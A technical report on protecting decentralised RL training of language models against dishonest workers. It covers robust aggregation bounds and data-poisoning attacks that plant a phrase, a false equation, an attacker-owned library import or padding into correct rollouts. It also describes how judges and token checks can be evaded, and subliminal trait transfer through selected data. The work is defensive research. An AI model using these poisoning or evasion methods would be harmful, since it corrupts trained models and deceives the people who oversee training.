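In a simple example, a logistic policy with one weight solves a prompt one time in 16. The gradient of its log-probability is 15/16 for a success and −1/16 for a failure. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the advantages are 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. Multiplying each advantage by its gradient gives contributions of 3.63 from the success and 0.016 from each failure. The mean contribution is 0.242, while the median is 0.016, one fifteenth as large. A trimmed mean that drops even one value from each end also gives 0.016, because it drops the success.

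If each worker averages 64 such groups, in which the number of successes varies by chance, the honest workers' averages lie around 0.18 with a spread of about 0.02. The single rollouts in the group above have a spread of 0.88. A median of the averages keeps almost all the signal, and a dishonest worker can deviate far less while still passing for an honest one.

Grouping doesn't help when successes are even rarer. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove one of their lower bounds with data that are almost always zero and so rarely large that only about 2f of the K workers ever see a large value, where f is the number of dishonest workers. The server can't reliably distinguish this case from one in which large values never occur and dishonest workers invented the reports. A robust rule has the same difficulty with a solution that only a few workers find. A trainer that recomputes rewards can avoid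 this problem because it can verify a correct answer whoever sent it, although the worker may still have planted the text around the answer.

### Estimating a mean from untrusted batches

Statisticians study the underlying problem as robust mean estimation from batches. Several sources each send a batch of samples. Most sources are honest, but the rest may send anything. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) describes a typical case, in which no single user's batch is large enough to learn from and the adversary chooses its batches after seeing the honest ones.

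*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives a small example of why batches help, in which an adversary wrote one of three batches. If the learner uses the two that agree best, its error shrinks as the batches grow, even though a third of the data is false. This works because the adversary's batch has to be nearly accurate to agree with an honest one.

The same paper states the limit for any method as η + β/√(2n), where β is the share of bad batches, n is the batch size, and η is how far the honest sources' distributions may differ from the true one. With β = 0.1 and n = 50, the second term is 0.01. Larger batches don't reduce η. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) also allows for differences between honest sources and extends the approach to continuous data and classification.

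All these results assume batches of roughly equal size. Open networks do not have them, since a worker with a data-centre card sends many more rollouts than one with a gaming card. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a rule for unequal batches called Weighted-Clique. In the version they published in 2023, Chen and colleagues call it COW. It estimates a single number in five steps:

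1. Average each worker's batch.
2. Cap the batch sizes, so that the 2αK largest batches count as no larger than the next one down.
3. Draw an interval around each average, with a half-width of σ√(2 log(2K/δ)/n), where n is the capped size and δ is the accepted chance of failure.
4. Find the largest set of workers whose intervals all share a point.
5. Average that set's averages, weighted by capped size.

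In the earlier example, seven honest workers sent numbers from 0.8 to 1.2 and three attackers sent −10. If each interval has a half-width of 0.4, the seven honest intervals all contain the points from 0.8 to 1.2, and the attackers' intervals don't overlap them. The rule therefore returns the honest mean, 1.01. If the attackers send 0.4 instead, their intervals run from 0 to 0.8 and share the point 0.8 with all the honest intervals, so the rule includes them and returns 0.83. The attackers can't lower the result further while all ten intervals share a point. More rollouts per worker would narrow the intervals and reduce this shift.

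Write ñ_j for worker j's capped batch size and n_cut for the cap. With high probability, the error is at most

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_j\tilde n_j}}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}+\frac{8\alpha K\sqrt{n_{\text{cut}}}}{\sum_j\tilde n_j}\,\sigma\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{2K}{\delta}}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling noise and the second is the attackers' contribution.

The cap wastes honest data, but Chen and colleagues prove that some waste is unavoidable. No method can achieve an error below the order of σ/√N, where N is the number of samples in the smallest (1 − 2α)K honest batches. Suppose that three of ten workers are dishonest, three honest workers send 10,000 rollouts each, and the other four send 16 each. The four small batches give N = 64, so the error is at least of order σ/8, even though honest workers sent over 30,000 rollouts. This is because the attackers can send three large batches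 centred on a slightly wrong value, leaving only the other 64 rollouts to distinguish them from the three large honest batches.

### Corrupt workers and scattered corruption

The error is much smaller when attackers control whole workers than when they can corrupt the same share of rollouts anywhere. With K workers and B rollouts each, Chen and colleagues compare the best possible errors, which are, ignoring constants and logarithms,

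$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt B}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\ \text{for whole workers},\qquad \sigma\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{KB}}\Big)\ \text{for scattered rollouts.}$$

With 100 workers, 64 rollouts each and 10% corruption, the error is 0.025σ when whole workers are corrupted and 0.11σ when the corrupted rollouts are scattered across workers. With 6,400 rollouts each, the error for whole workers falls to 0.0025σ, while the error for scattered rollouts stays at 0.10σ. Discarding the senders' names leaves the trainer with the larger error and brings no benefit.

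Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed both kinds of corruption together. In their model, a fraction α of workers have entirely false data and a fraction β of every other worker's examples are false. The unavoidable training error is of order

$$\alpha\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\beta\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The first term is the earlier limit for poisoned data, with the same ζ (differences between honest workers) and μ. In the second term, σ measures how much gradients differ within one worker's data.

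They conclude that wholly corrupt workers are the greater threat in practice, because federated datasets differ a lot between workers. That conclusion holds only if ζ is larger than σ. In a rollout network that draws every worker's prompts at random from one pool, honest workers' averages differ only by sampling noise, so ζ is much smaller than σ and scattered corruption is the greater threat.

Their algorithm reaches this error by trimming twice, first across each worker's examples and then across workers. A trainer with all the rollouts could do both trims. But trimming within a worker's rollouts would discard rare successes, as in the one-weight policy example. The first trim therefore suits tasks where honest rollouts have similar gradients.

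### Guarantees without the senders' names

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, proved guarantees for reinforcement learning when some episodes are corrupted. Their adversary knows the algorithm, watches each episode as it happens and can replace any reward or next state. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the episodes in the whole run. It can therefore corrupt every rollout in a few rounds, which would break the honest majority that robust rules need in each round.

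Under this model, every algorithm has at least a one-in-four chance, on some task, of returning a policy more than ε/(2(1 − γ)) worse than the best one, where γ is the discount factor. The largest possible return is about 1/(1 − γ), so this gap is about ε/2 of the maximum. The bound holds however much data the algorithm collects. The proof uses two tasks that no single policy does well on, and has the adversary make one look like the other.

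The positive results concern the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. For the policies in the analysis, each round reduces to a linear regression of the observed returns on known features. The algorithm then multiplies the fitted coefficients by a step size and adds them to the policy's weights.

This method is fairly robust without a filter, provided that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. If a fraction ε of the returns are false but bounded, the regression's mean squared error increases by order ε. The lost reward depends on the square root of that error, so the final policy's reward is within order √ε of the best policy's.

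If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the regression. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a robust version, Filtered Policy Gradient. It fits the data, computes how each data point would change the fit, and finds the direction in which these changes vary most. If the variance in that direction is above a threshold, it removes the points that are extreme in that direction and fits again. The guarantee weakens to ε^{1/4}. For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the lower limit is 0.01, and the guarantee is 0.1 when false rewards are bounded and 0.32 when they are not.

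A trainer that computes rewards itself is in the bounded case without any filtering, which is another reason to recompute them.

For a task with a finite table of states, however, the bound for the bounded case is of order √(|𝒜|κε/(1 − γ)⁵), where |𝒜| is the number of actions and κ (unrelated to the κ of robust rules) measures how well the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. With two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible return unless ε is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a language model, |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary, often over 100,000. The theorem shows how the damage scales with ε, but the constants make its bound too large to be useful for a language model.

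It also assumes that expected returns are a linear function of known features and that training can start from states with good coverage. A variant that explores by itself has a bound of order d²ε^{1/7}, where d is the number of features, so the bound becomes meaningless for large d.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO, a standard policy gradient method, and tested it on six simulated robot tasks. The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. Ordinary TRPO failed on all six, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. On the hardest task, ordinary TRPO still worked with multipliers up to 4, which fits the theory for bounded rewards. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, ordinary TRPO trained a simulated animal to run backwards.

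So filtering single episodes can work, but these tasks give rewards throughout an episode, and the most damaging false rewards were also the easiest to spot. Neither is true of a mathematics problem that gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The filter also has to compute the main direction of variation in a matrix with one row per episode and one column per weight, which Zhang and colleagues say is too demanding for large networks.

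### Guarantees that use the senders' names

Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows which worker sent what, and under this assumption the damage disappears as data accumulate. Their algorithms work on tasks with a finite table of states and a fixed number of steps, H, and plan backwards from the last step. For every state and action, each worker reports how many times it has taken that action in that state, and the average of its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Weighted-Clique combines these averages into one estimate. The workers send only these counts and averages, which a trainer could compute from rollouts, so the simulation argument applies here too.

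In the online version, Byzan-UCBVI, workers gather new data with the current policy. The server adds a bonus to poorly known actions so that the policy tries them. All honest workers run the same policy, which keeps their batches even. A worker asks for a new policy only when one of its counts has doubled, and the server limits the number of requests it will accept from each worker, so attackers can't force endless updates. If α is at most (1 − 1/K)/3, the honest workers' total shortfall over T episodes each is of order

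$$(1+\alpha\sqrt K)\,H^2|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,K\,T}$$

where |𝒮| is the number of states. Per episode, the part due to attackers is proportional to α/√T and falls to zero. With 100 workers and α = 0.1, attackers double the bound.

The offline version, Byzan-PEVI, learns from logged data and subtracts a penalty from poorly known actions instead of adding a bonus. It needs α below one third. Its loss compared with a chosen target policy is at most of order

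$$H\,p_0+\sqrt{\kappa\,\kappa_{\text{even}}}\;H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}\;\frac{1+\alpha\sqrt K}{\sqrt N}$$

where N is the number of honest episodes, κ measures how well the data match the target policy and κ_even measures how unevenly the honest workers' data are spread. The term p₀ is the expected number of times per episode that the target policy visits a state and action that fewer than 2αK + 1 honest workers have covered. With three dishonest workers in ten, all seven honest workers must have covered it. More data from the same places does not reduce p₀.

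Newer work gives sharper rates for Q-learning, which learns a table of the expected return from each state and action. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026), Maity and Mitra combined workers' estimates by sorting them into buckets, averaging each bucket and taking the median. The attackers' term was of order √α/√T for T samples per worker. A month later, Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, improved it to α/√T with a trimmed mean:

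$$\text{error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}KT}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}$$

Here λ_min is how often a worker visits its least-visited state-action pair, and the formula omits logarithms and factors of 1 − γ. In both papers, the attackers' term shrinks as T grows because each worker averages all its samples for each table entry before the server aggregates. The server freezes the table for the whole epoch. Maity and Mitra also extend the result to samples from one continuous run, in which each state depends on the one before.

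| Result | What attackers corrupt | Damage, ignoring constants | Falls with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, limit for any method | Fraction ε of episodes | ε | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, bounded rewards | Fraction ε of episodes | √ε | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, unbounded rewards | Fraction ε of episodes | ε^{1/4} | No |
| Chen and colleagues, online | Fraction α of workers | α/√T per episode | Yes |
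| Maity and Mitra, October 2026 | Fraction α of workers | α/√T | Yes |

### What the raw rollouts add

Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can reduce the attackers' term below the order of α/√T, even if the server sees every raw observation. Their proof uses a task with one state and one action, where the only unknown is the average reward. Each worker is dishonest with probability α, and dishonest workers choose their numbers so that two different average rewards produce identical data.

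Having the raw rollouts therefore doesn't allow a statistical rule with a better rate. But the proof assumes that the server has no other way to tell a false observation from a true one. That assumption fails for rollouts, because the server can recompute rewards and test whether the assigned model plausibly wrote the text. The advantage of rollouts over worker-computed updates comes from these checks.

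The upper and lower bounds match in α and T but not in the discount factor γ. The upper bound grows as (1 − γ)^{−5/2} and the lower bound as (1 − γ)^{−1}, a 1,000-fold difference when γ = 0.99.

### False identities

Extra accounts can weaken a robust rule before they form a majority. Suppose ten honest workers send 64 rollouts each and an attacker opens eight accounts. If each false account also sends 64 rollouts, the attacker's term in the Weighted-Clique bound is 0.44σ times a logarithmic factor. If each sends only one, the cap falls to 1 and the term rises to 3.6σ, so the attacker makes the guarantee about eight times worse by sending 8 rollouts instead of 512. A minimum batch size would prevent this but would also exclude small honest workers.

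Once the false accounts outnumber the honest ones, every rule that counts accounts fails. A trainer that receives rollouts could instead cut each account's accepted rollouts into fixed-size batches and apply the robust rule to the batches. The dishonest share would then be a share of rollouts. An attacker with 300 accounts and 10% of the rollouts, facing 100 honest workers, would have 75% of the accounts but only about 10% of the batches. This helps as long as faking a rollout takes about as much compute as generating one. A server in the update design can't do the same, because a false vector takes almost no compute to make and the server can't tell how many rollouts went into it.

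### Where language models depart from the theory

The results of Chen and colleagues and of Maity and Mitra assume a table with one entry for each state and action, and workers have to visit each relevant entry many times. A language model's state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so almost no state recurs and the bounds are uninformative. Averaging by worker can still be used with a language model, since it is only arithmetic on gradients, but without the guarantee of a near-optimal policy.

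GRPO also changes the objective whose gradient is estimated. If rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation gives, on average, the gradient of 2 arcsin √q, where q is the probability of solving the prompt. The policy gradient theorems concern the gradient of q itself. Following either gradient increases q on any one prompt, but the two weight prompts differently, so a convergence theorem for GRPO would have to be about the arcsine objective. This is true whether workers send rollouts or updates.

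Stale rollouts also violate the theorems' assumption that honest workers sample from the weights at which the gradient is taken. In INTELLECT-2, the workers' weights were at least two steps old. To correct for a changed policy, Fan and colleagues assume that the ratio of a rollout's probabilities under the two policies has limited variance. This is hard to defend for long texts, because a ratio of only 1.001 per token becomes about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Trainers therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which is more stable but only partly corrects for the changed policy. If workers also have different delays, their honest gradients estimate different values, and attackers can disguise their gradients as part of this variation, however many rollouts each worker sends.

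The optimizer can also invalidate a guarantee. The convergence theorems for policy gradients covered in this report assume a step along the combined vector. Most language-model trainers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the honest gradient for two weights is steady at (1, 0.001) and attackers shift it to (1, −0.001). The error is only 0.002, while the gradient's length is about 1. But Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, so the second weight moves as far as the first, in the wrong direction. A useful guarantee would have to limit the error relative to each weight's own gradient.

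Even a perfect bound on the gradient error does little to rule out failures on rare inputs. Expected reward is an average over prompts, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.001 of the best average could still fail completely on one prompt in a thousand. If the unwanted behaviour does not reduce reward, the average does not change. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse only attackers who want to raise the overall error, and leave targeted attacks to future work.

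An honest majority is also least certain on rare prompts. When Maity and Mitra extend their analysis to workers who each see only part of a task, they need an honest majority among the workers who see each state-action pair. If only five of 100 workers receive a certain kind of prompt and three of those five are dishonest, attackers who make up 3% of the network control what the policy learns about it. Maity and Mitra's theorem also requires a minimum number of workers for each state-action pair. With 100 pairs, 10,000 samples per worker and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 40.

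### Assumption by assumption

The table takes the update design's guarantees as the starting point and applies the robust rule to gradients that the trainer computes from rollouts.

| Assumption or promise | Verdict | Reason, or the change required |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest workers may send any vector | Carries over | Tokens can produce only some vectors |
| Small honest spread through averaging | Carries over | Only if the trainer averages by worker; fails on single rollouts |
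| Dishonest workers cannot alter honest vectors | With a change | Each comparison group must come from one worker |
| Honest majority of workers | With a change | False identities defeat a count of accounts; count fixed-size batches of checked rollouts |
| Equal batch sizes | With a change | Cap large batches and set a minimum size |
| One common task | With a change | Draw every worker's prompts at random from one pool |
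| Samples from the current policy | With a change | Limit the age of rollouts and correct with probability ratios, which leaves some error |
| Honest vectors estimate the gradient of expected reward | With a change | Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective |
| A plain gradient step | Fails | Adam can magnify small errors in individual weights |
| A finite table of states, or returns linear in known features | Fails | A language model's states almost never recur, and nobody knows suitable features in advance |
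| A small gradient error rules out bad behaviour on rare inputs | Fails | Never guaranteed in either design |

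## What gets past the checks on rollouts?

A rollout can answer the assigned prompt correctly and still teach the policy behavior its trainers don't want. The main demonstration is *Hail to the Thief*, in which Blagoev and colleagues poisoned language models by sending them correct solutions that contained unwanted text. They released it in November 2025, and a revised version appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026.

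The attack exploits the fact that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In these experiments, a maths answer earned a reward of 1 if the correct result appeared between two answer tags, and 0 otherwise. An attacker that knows the result, perhaps because the dataset is public, can therefore write anything in the reasoning. The unlikely tokens it adds also have the largest gradients, so the policy may learn them faster than the solution around them. According to Blagoev and colleagues, rewards for individual steps would help little because they depend on certain features of a solution, not on every word.

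### Vertical and horizontal groups

The experiments simulate a peer-to-peer network where every node trains on the answers from all nodes. In the vertical setting, each node picks its own prompts and generates all the answers in each prompt's comparison group. In the horizontal setting, all nodes answer the same prompts, and each node contributes a few answers to every group.

The two settings are equivalent if all the nodes are honest and run the same model, but they give an attacker different powers. A vertical attacker controls every reward in its own groups and can choose prompts that suit its attack. A horizontal attacker can add answers to every group, but they compete with honest ones.

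Blagoev and colleagues ran four nodes, one of them malicious. In some experiments, the nodes trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. In others, they trained the coding version of the same model on maths problems that it solved by writing Python. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 answers each, so the attacker supplied 96 of the 384 answers.

### Four attacks

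The simplest attack put the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning. In the horizontal setting, honest models were writing it in nearly all their answers within 20 iterations. The wording hardly matters, because the attack also worked with a nonsense phrase in front of every sentence.

A second attack taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5. The attacker used the vertical setting to answer only problems that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. After 20 iterations, the honest models made the error in more than half of the relevant answers to new problems, while their scores on other problems barely changed. Sometimes a model wrote 2 × 2 = 5 but then used the correct value of 4, which would make the error harder to notice from final answers.

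The third attack taught coding models to import an unnecessary library that an attacker could own. The library did ordinary arithmetic, so the programs still gave the right answers, but its owner could later change what it does. This attack is the most worrying of the four for a model that people will use as an agent, since one bad line can compromise the machine that runs it.

The fourth attack, which Blagoev and colleagues describe in the ACL version, spreads correct but needlessly long answers. It is a denial-of-service attack because a policy that learns to give such answers needs more compute for every later rollout.

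In the horizontal setting, the phrase attack succeeded every time within 20 iterations when three or six of the 12 answers in each group were poisoned, but rarely when only one was. If every honest answer fails, the formula for a group's update gives the poisoned answers a combined weight of 0.43 when there are three and 0.28 when there is one. That difference looks too small to explain the result. But once half of the honest answers succeed, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.08, so an attack with one poisoned answer per group may not have enough time to succeed before the honest models improve.

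A vertical attacker doesn't face this competition. With a smaller share of the network, it poisons fewer groups, but each poisoned group keeps its full effect, so a small attacker may need only more iterations. Blagoev and colleagues found that the effect is greatest when half of a group is poisoned and the other half fails on purpose. Poisoning a fifth of the group still gives 80% of that effect.

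### Testing each token

If all nodes hold the same weights, a node can run an incoming answer through its own model in one pass and check whether the model could have produced each token under the agreed sampling settings. This check resembles the token test in grail and takes little compute. The check caught every answer with the planted phrase, but only 21.5% of those with the false equation.

After "2 + 2 =", the model gives "5" a small probability that is sometimes high enough to pass. A percentile test like grail's would probably do worse, because one unlikely token in a few hundred doesn't change the 10th percentile.

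An attacker can also tune its output to match the statistic that the validator measures. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's sampling temperature until its tokens had the same average log-probability as the genuine model's. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than chance. They matched only one average, so checking several statistics at once should make this harder.

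Networks that mix different models cannot use the token test. *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026) trained such mixtures, for example a 1.5-billion-parameter model alongside one twice as large. Its method drops an answer only if the answer is very unlike the receiving model's own text and has a negative advantage. It keeps every answer with a positive advantage, on the theory that these give the model a direction to move in. This is sensible when the nodes are honest, but it means the filter can never remove a correct answer with a planted phrase.

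The method reduces the weight of tokens that the receiving model finds less likely than the sender did, but it relies on the probabilities that the sender reports. A dishonest node could therefore report very low probabilities and get the maximum weight of 2. *F-TIS* includes no test with attackers. It also found that the horizontal setting hurt learning, especially for the larger model. Honest networks of mixed models therefore have a reason to choose the vertical setting, where attackers have more control.

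### Asking another model to judge

The other defence that Blagoev and colleagues tested works with any mixture of models. Each node uses a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether every sentence and step in an incoming answer is acceptable. If the judge rejects an answer, its reward becomes 0. The judge accepted 8.3% of the answers with the planted phrase and 4.8% of those with the false equation, so it did slightly worse than the token test on the phrase and much better on the equation.

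The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score because untrained models write mostly gibberish at first. If it ranked the answers, a poisoned solution would still rank above almost all the others.

A rejected answer stays in its group as a failure, and how much this helps depends on the honest answers. Suppose a group of 12 contains three poisoned answers. If four honest answers succeed and the judge rejects all three poisoned ones, each poisoned answer gets an advantage of −0.71, and training pushes the phrase down. But if every honest answer fails and the judge accepts just one poisoned answer, that answer's advantage is 3.32, compared with 1.73 if all three were accepted. With the acceptance rate above, and if the judge decides on each answer independently, it accepts at least one of the three 23% of the time. The judge therefore protects least at the start of training on a hard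 task, when honest answers rarely succeed.

The judge also slowed learning in honest models, presumably because it rejected some sound answers. Training treats those answers as failures too, and so discourages good reasoning.

Code was harder to judge than maths. In a blog post about the first version, Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they had not got the judge to work on programming tasks. For the revised paper, they gave the judge separate instructions for reviewing code line by line, and they state in the abstract that the defences prevent every attack except the long answers. This is true only when the two defences are used together, since the token test alone missed most of the false equations.

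Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, the model used as the judge, so an attacker who learned the judge's instructions could test answers on a private copy and send only those that pass. At an acceptance rate of 8.3%, that takes about 12 attempts per accepted answer. The attacker could also include phrases in an answer designed to mislead the judge. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this second risk and leave it to future work.

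A judge also adds another model that the network has to trust. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a hidden preference for one animal and had it score lists of invented words or numbers that a small model wrote. The lists never named the animal. After 80 GRPO steps, the small model's preferences had moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were slight. A typical one raised the probability of the animal's name relative to a rival's by about 7%, compared with a parallel run that used a different judge. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and the small model came from different model families, as a Llama judge and a Qwen policy do. A yes-or-no verdict also carries less information than the graded scores they used. The effect is therefore more a reason to choose the judge carefully than to do without one.

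### Why long answers get through

If the padding in a correct solution repeats or double-checks earlier steps, the policy will often give it high probabilities, so it passes the token test. The solution also contains nothing false or irrelevant for the judge to mark down. The judge's instructions for maths include checking whether the answer is succinct, but there is no clear point at which a careful answer becomes too long.

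The remedy is probably to change the reward, because a plain correctness reward is the same at any length. Under the length penalty in INTELLECT-2, a correct answer that ran 2,000 tokens over the requested length would lose 0.6 of its reward. The penalty works only if the trainer counts the tokens itself.

### Defences that failed

Filtering out answers with unusual rewards is the closest equivalent to federated learning's outlier filters. Blagoev and colleagues reject it because it would discard the rare honest successes that a model needs early in training. The filter would also fail later in training, when most honest answers are correct and a poisoned answer earns the same reward as they do.

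A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning. Letting the policy judge incoming answers also failed, because it received no feedback on which answers were malicious, so its best strategy for earning reward was to accept everything. When the policy rewrote the answers instead, it sometimes removed the planted text and sometimes copied it.

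### How strong is the evidence?

The mechanism is convincing because it follows from the formula for the advantage and appeared with several kinds of text on two tasks. A central trainer that accepted unchecked rollouts would make the same update from them, so the weakness is not limited to peer-to-peer networks.

The speed of the attack is less certain because the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate listed in *F-TIS*. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* also used the lower rate, to keep distributed training stable. At that rate, poisoning might take far more than 20 iterations, which would leave more time to notice it. The models were also small, and the 8-billion-parameter judge was much better at math than the policy it protected. A network that trains a strong model may not have a judge that much better than the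 policy.

The defences were tested only against attackers who didn't try to evade them, so the detection rates are best read as upper estimates. However, the 2 + 2 = 5 attack relied on the attacker choosing the prompts, which some networks don't allow. INTELLECT-2 and grail assign the prompts, so an attacker there would have to wait for suitable problems, which are rare in the dataset.

The experiments also don't test any robust aggregation rules from federated learning. In their blog post, Blagoev and colleagues say that such rules are not directly applicable because nodes exchange text instead of numbers. But a node that receives text can compute one gradient per sender and apply a trimmed mean to those gradients. If only one sender in four promotes the phrase, its gradient may stand out in the weights that matter for that phrase, or it may be lost in the ordinary noise across 1.5 billion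 weights. Testing this would take little compute and would directly inform the choice between the two designs.

No independent replication seems to have appeared in 2026. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* accepts the result without testing it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies networks in which each node holds a slice of the model's layers. A node holding middle layers can plant a backdoor without seeing the training text. The experiments use supervised training, but the paper says the attack should also work in reinforcement learning. Gensyn, the company where Blagoev and Ersoy work, has archived RL Swarm, its own network for this kind of training, and its documentation lists no official swarms as running.

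### Reproducing a rollout from its seed

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter check for networks with a single model. If the network fixes the random seed for each rollout and all machines' calculations match to the last bit, an honest worker can produce only one text for each prompt. A validator can generate that text again and reject any submission that differs by even one token.

This would stop all four attacks as the paper tested them, because the planted phrase, the false equation, the unneeded library and the padding all require the worker to replace tokens that the policy would have sampled.

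Software now exists to provide the identical arithmetic that was missing. Gensyn's REE system fixes the order in which machines add numbers and controls how they round. It supports models of up to 72 billion parameters and gives the same output on any supported hardware, but it runs more slowly. All parties also need compatible versions, because an update can change the last bits of a calculation and make an honest result fail.

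REE's verification command repeats the entire generation. A trainer that ran it on every rollout would be generating all the rollouts itself, so the workers would save it no computation. It could check only a random sample, but then some poisoned rollouts would reach training. It could instead use the seeded test by Karvonen and colleagues, which needs only one pass over the finished text and tolerates small rounding differences.

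That tolerance leaves some room for cheating. If the policy gives "4" a probability of 99% and "5" a probability of 0.1%, a planted "5" would typically trail the validator's choice by about 7 points. That is far more than rounding normally explains, so a check on the largest gap should find it. Karvonen and colleagues tested a related case, in which a faulty sampler replaced 1% of its choices with a random pick from the two most likely tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model with mixed hardware, scores that emphasize rare, large gaps revealed the fault, but the average gap did not. They also caution that a test over 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer in it.

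Reproducing a rollout exactly shows only that a given model wrote a given text. Gensyn's documentation likewise says that its receipts do not establish that the prompt or the output is correct. If an attack has already succeeded, the policy itself produces the planted phrase, so honest workers' rollouts will contain it and still reproduce exactly. The phrase doesn't affect the reward, so training does not push the policy to drop it. Checks therefore have to be in place from the first iteration.

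### Choosing among genuine rollouts

A worker can also generate more rollouts than it needs and submit only the ones it likes. Each submitted rollout is genuine, so no test of a single rollout can detect the selection.

Selection can only amplify what the policy already does. No realistic number of attempts will produce "All hail to the thief" from a policy that would never write it. But if 5% of correct answers have some unwanted feature, a worker must generate about 20 correct answers for each one it keeps. Each successful round makes the feature more common, so the worker needs fewer answers in later rounds.

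The chosen texts may not even share a visible feature. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies a method that selects from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. It first measures how much more likely a model is to give the better answer than the worse one. It then adds an instruction that describes a trait, measures again, and keeps the pairs for which the difference grows most, without altering them. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait more than training on a random selection did, and the effect carried over to other models.

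A GRPO comparison group also contains better and worse answers, so a worker who selected both could plausibly produce a similar effect. Nobody seems to have tested this. In the published result, the attacker selected the entire dataset, whereas a worker selects only its own share and the policy changes every round.

A judge is unlikely to catch such signals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used fixed rules and GPT-4.1 as a judge to remove every visible reference to a trait from a model's outputs, but models trained on what remained still picked up the trait in all eight new tasks. Those outputs came from a model that already had the trait, so seeded reproduction would exclude them. The paper also presents a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovers from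 the selected data prompts that describe the hidden trait. Given these results, Blagoev and colleagues' claim that an attack of this kind is "virtually impossible to defend against" now looks too pessimistic.

The network can make selection harder by numbering the seeds and requiring every rollout in a group, so that a worker can withhold only whole groups. The average over 12 independent rollouts varies about 3.5 times less than a single rollout, which leaves the worker less variation to exploit. But withholding a group looks the same as having a slow or unreliable machine, so a network that punishes every missing group will also lose honest workers.

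## What gets past robust rules on updates?

A robust rule limits the error in one round, but training can repeat that error thousands of times. Suppose the seven honest workers in the earlier ten-worker example again average 1.01, but the three Byzantine workers each send 0.8 instead of −10. One honest worker also sends 0.8, so the false numbers don't look unusual.

| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.8 |
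|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.29 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Median after nearest neighbour mixing | 1.01 | 0.94 at most |

The median and the trimmed mean each give identical results in both cases, because the attackers rank lowest either way. Krum and mixing do worse against the quiet attack, because the attackers no longer stand out from the honest workers. The plain mean does as well as the median.

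### Why a bounded error adds up

A step that is 6% too short does little harm, but the same shift matters more for a weight that has already reached its best value, where the true gradient is zero. If every number in the example is lower by 1, the honest mean is about 0 and the median is −0.05. Over 100 rounds with a step size of 1, the attackers' shift moves the weight by 5 because it always has the same sign. Honest noise alone would move the weight by about 0.5, because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

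The weight doesn't drift forever, because the honest gradient pushes it back. Suppose that a weight at distance w from its best value costs μw²/2 in reward, where μ measures how sharply the reward falls. The honest gradient then has size μw, and it balances a constant shift b when w = b/μ. At that point the lost reward is

$$\frac{b^2}{2\mu}$$

With b = 0.05 and μ = 1, the loss is 0.00125. With μ = 0.001, the weight ends up 50 units away and the loss is 1.25. A limit on the gradient's error therefore doesn't by itself limit the loss.

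Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any method that doesn't track workers from round to round must suffer some loss of this kind. With enough workers, such a method has an error of at least order ασ²/μ on some problem, however long it trains. The same limit applies to every method if different workers can be dishonest in each round. This is consistent with the earlier theorems. The error term from dishonest workers never vanishes for FedPG-BR and ByzPG, which allow the dishonest workers to change between rounds, but it does vanish for the algorithm of Ganesh and colleagues, which assumes that the same workers stay dishonest.

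Some robust rules harm training even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers, with half the images from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the classifier learned only the two most common classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

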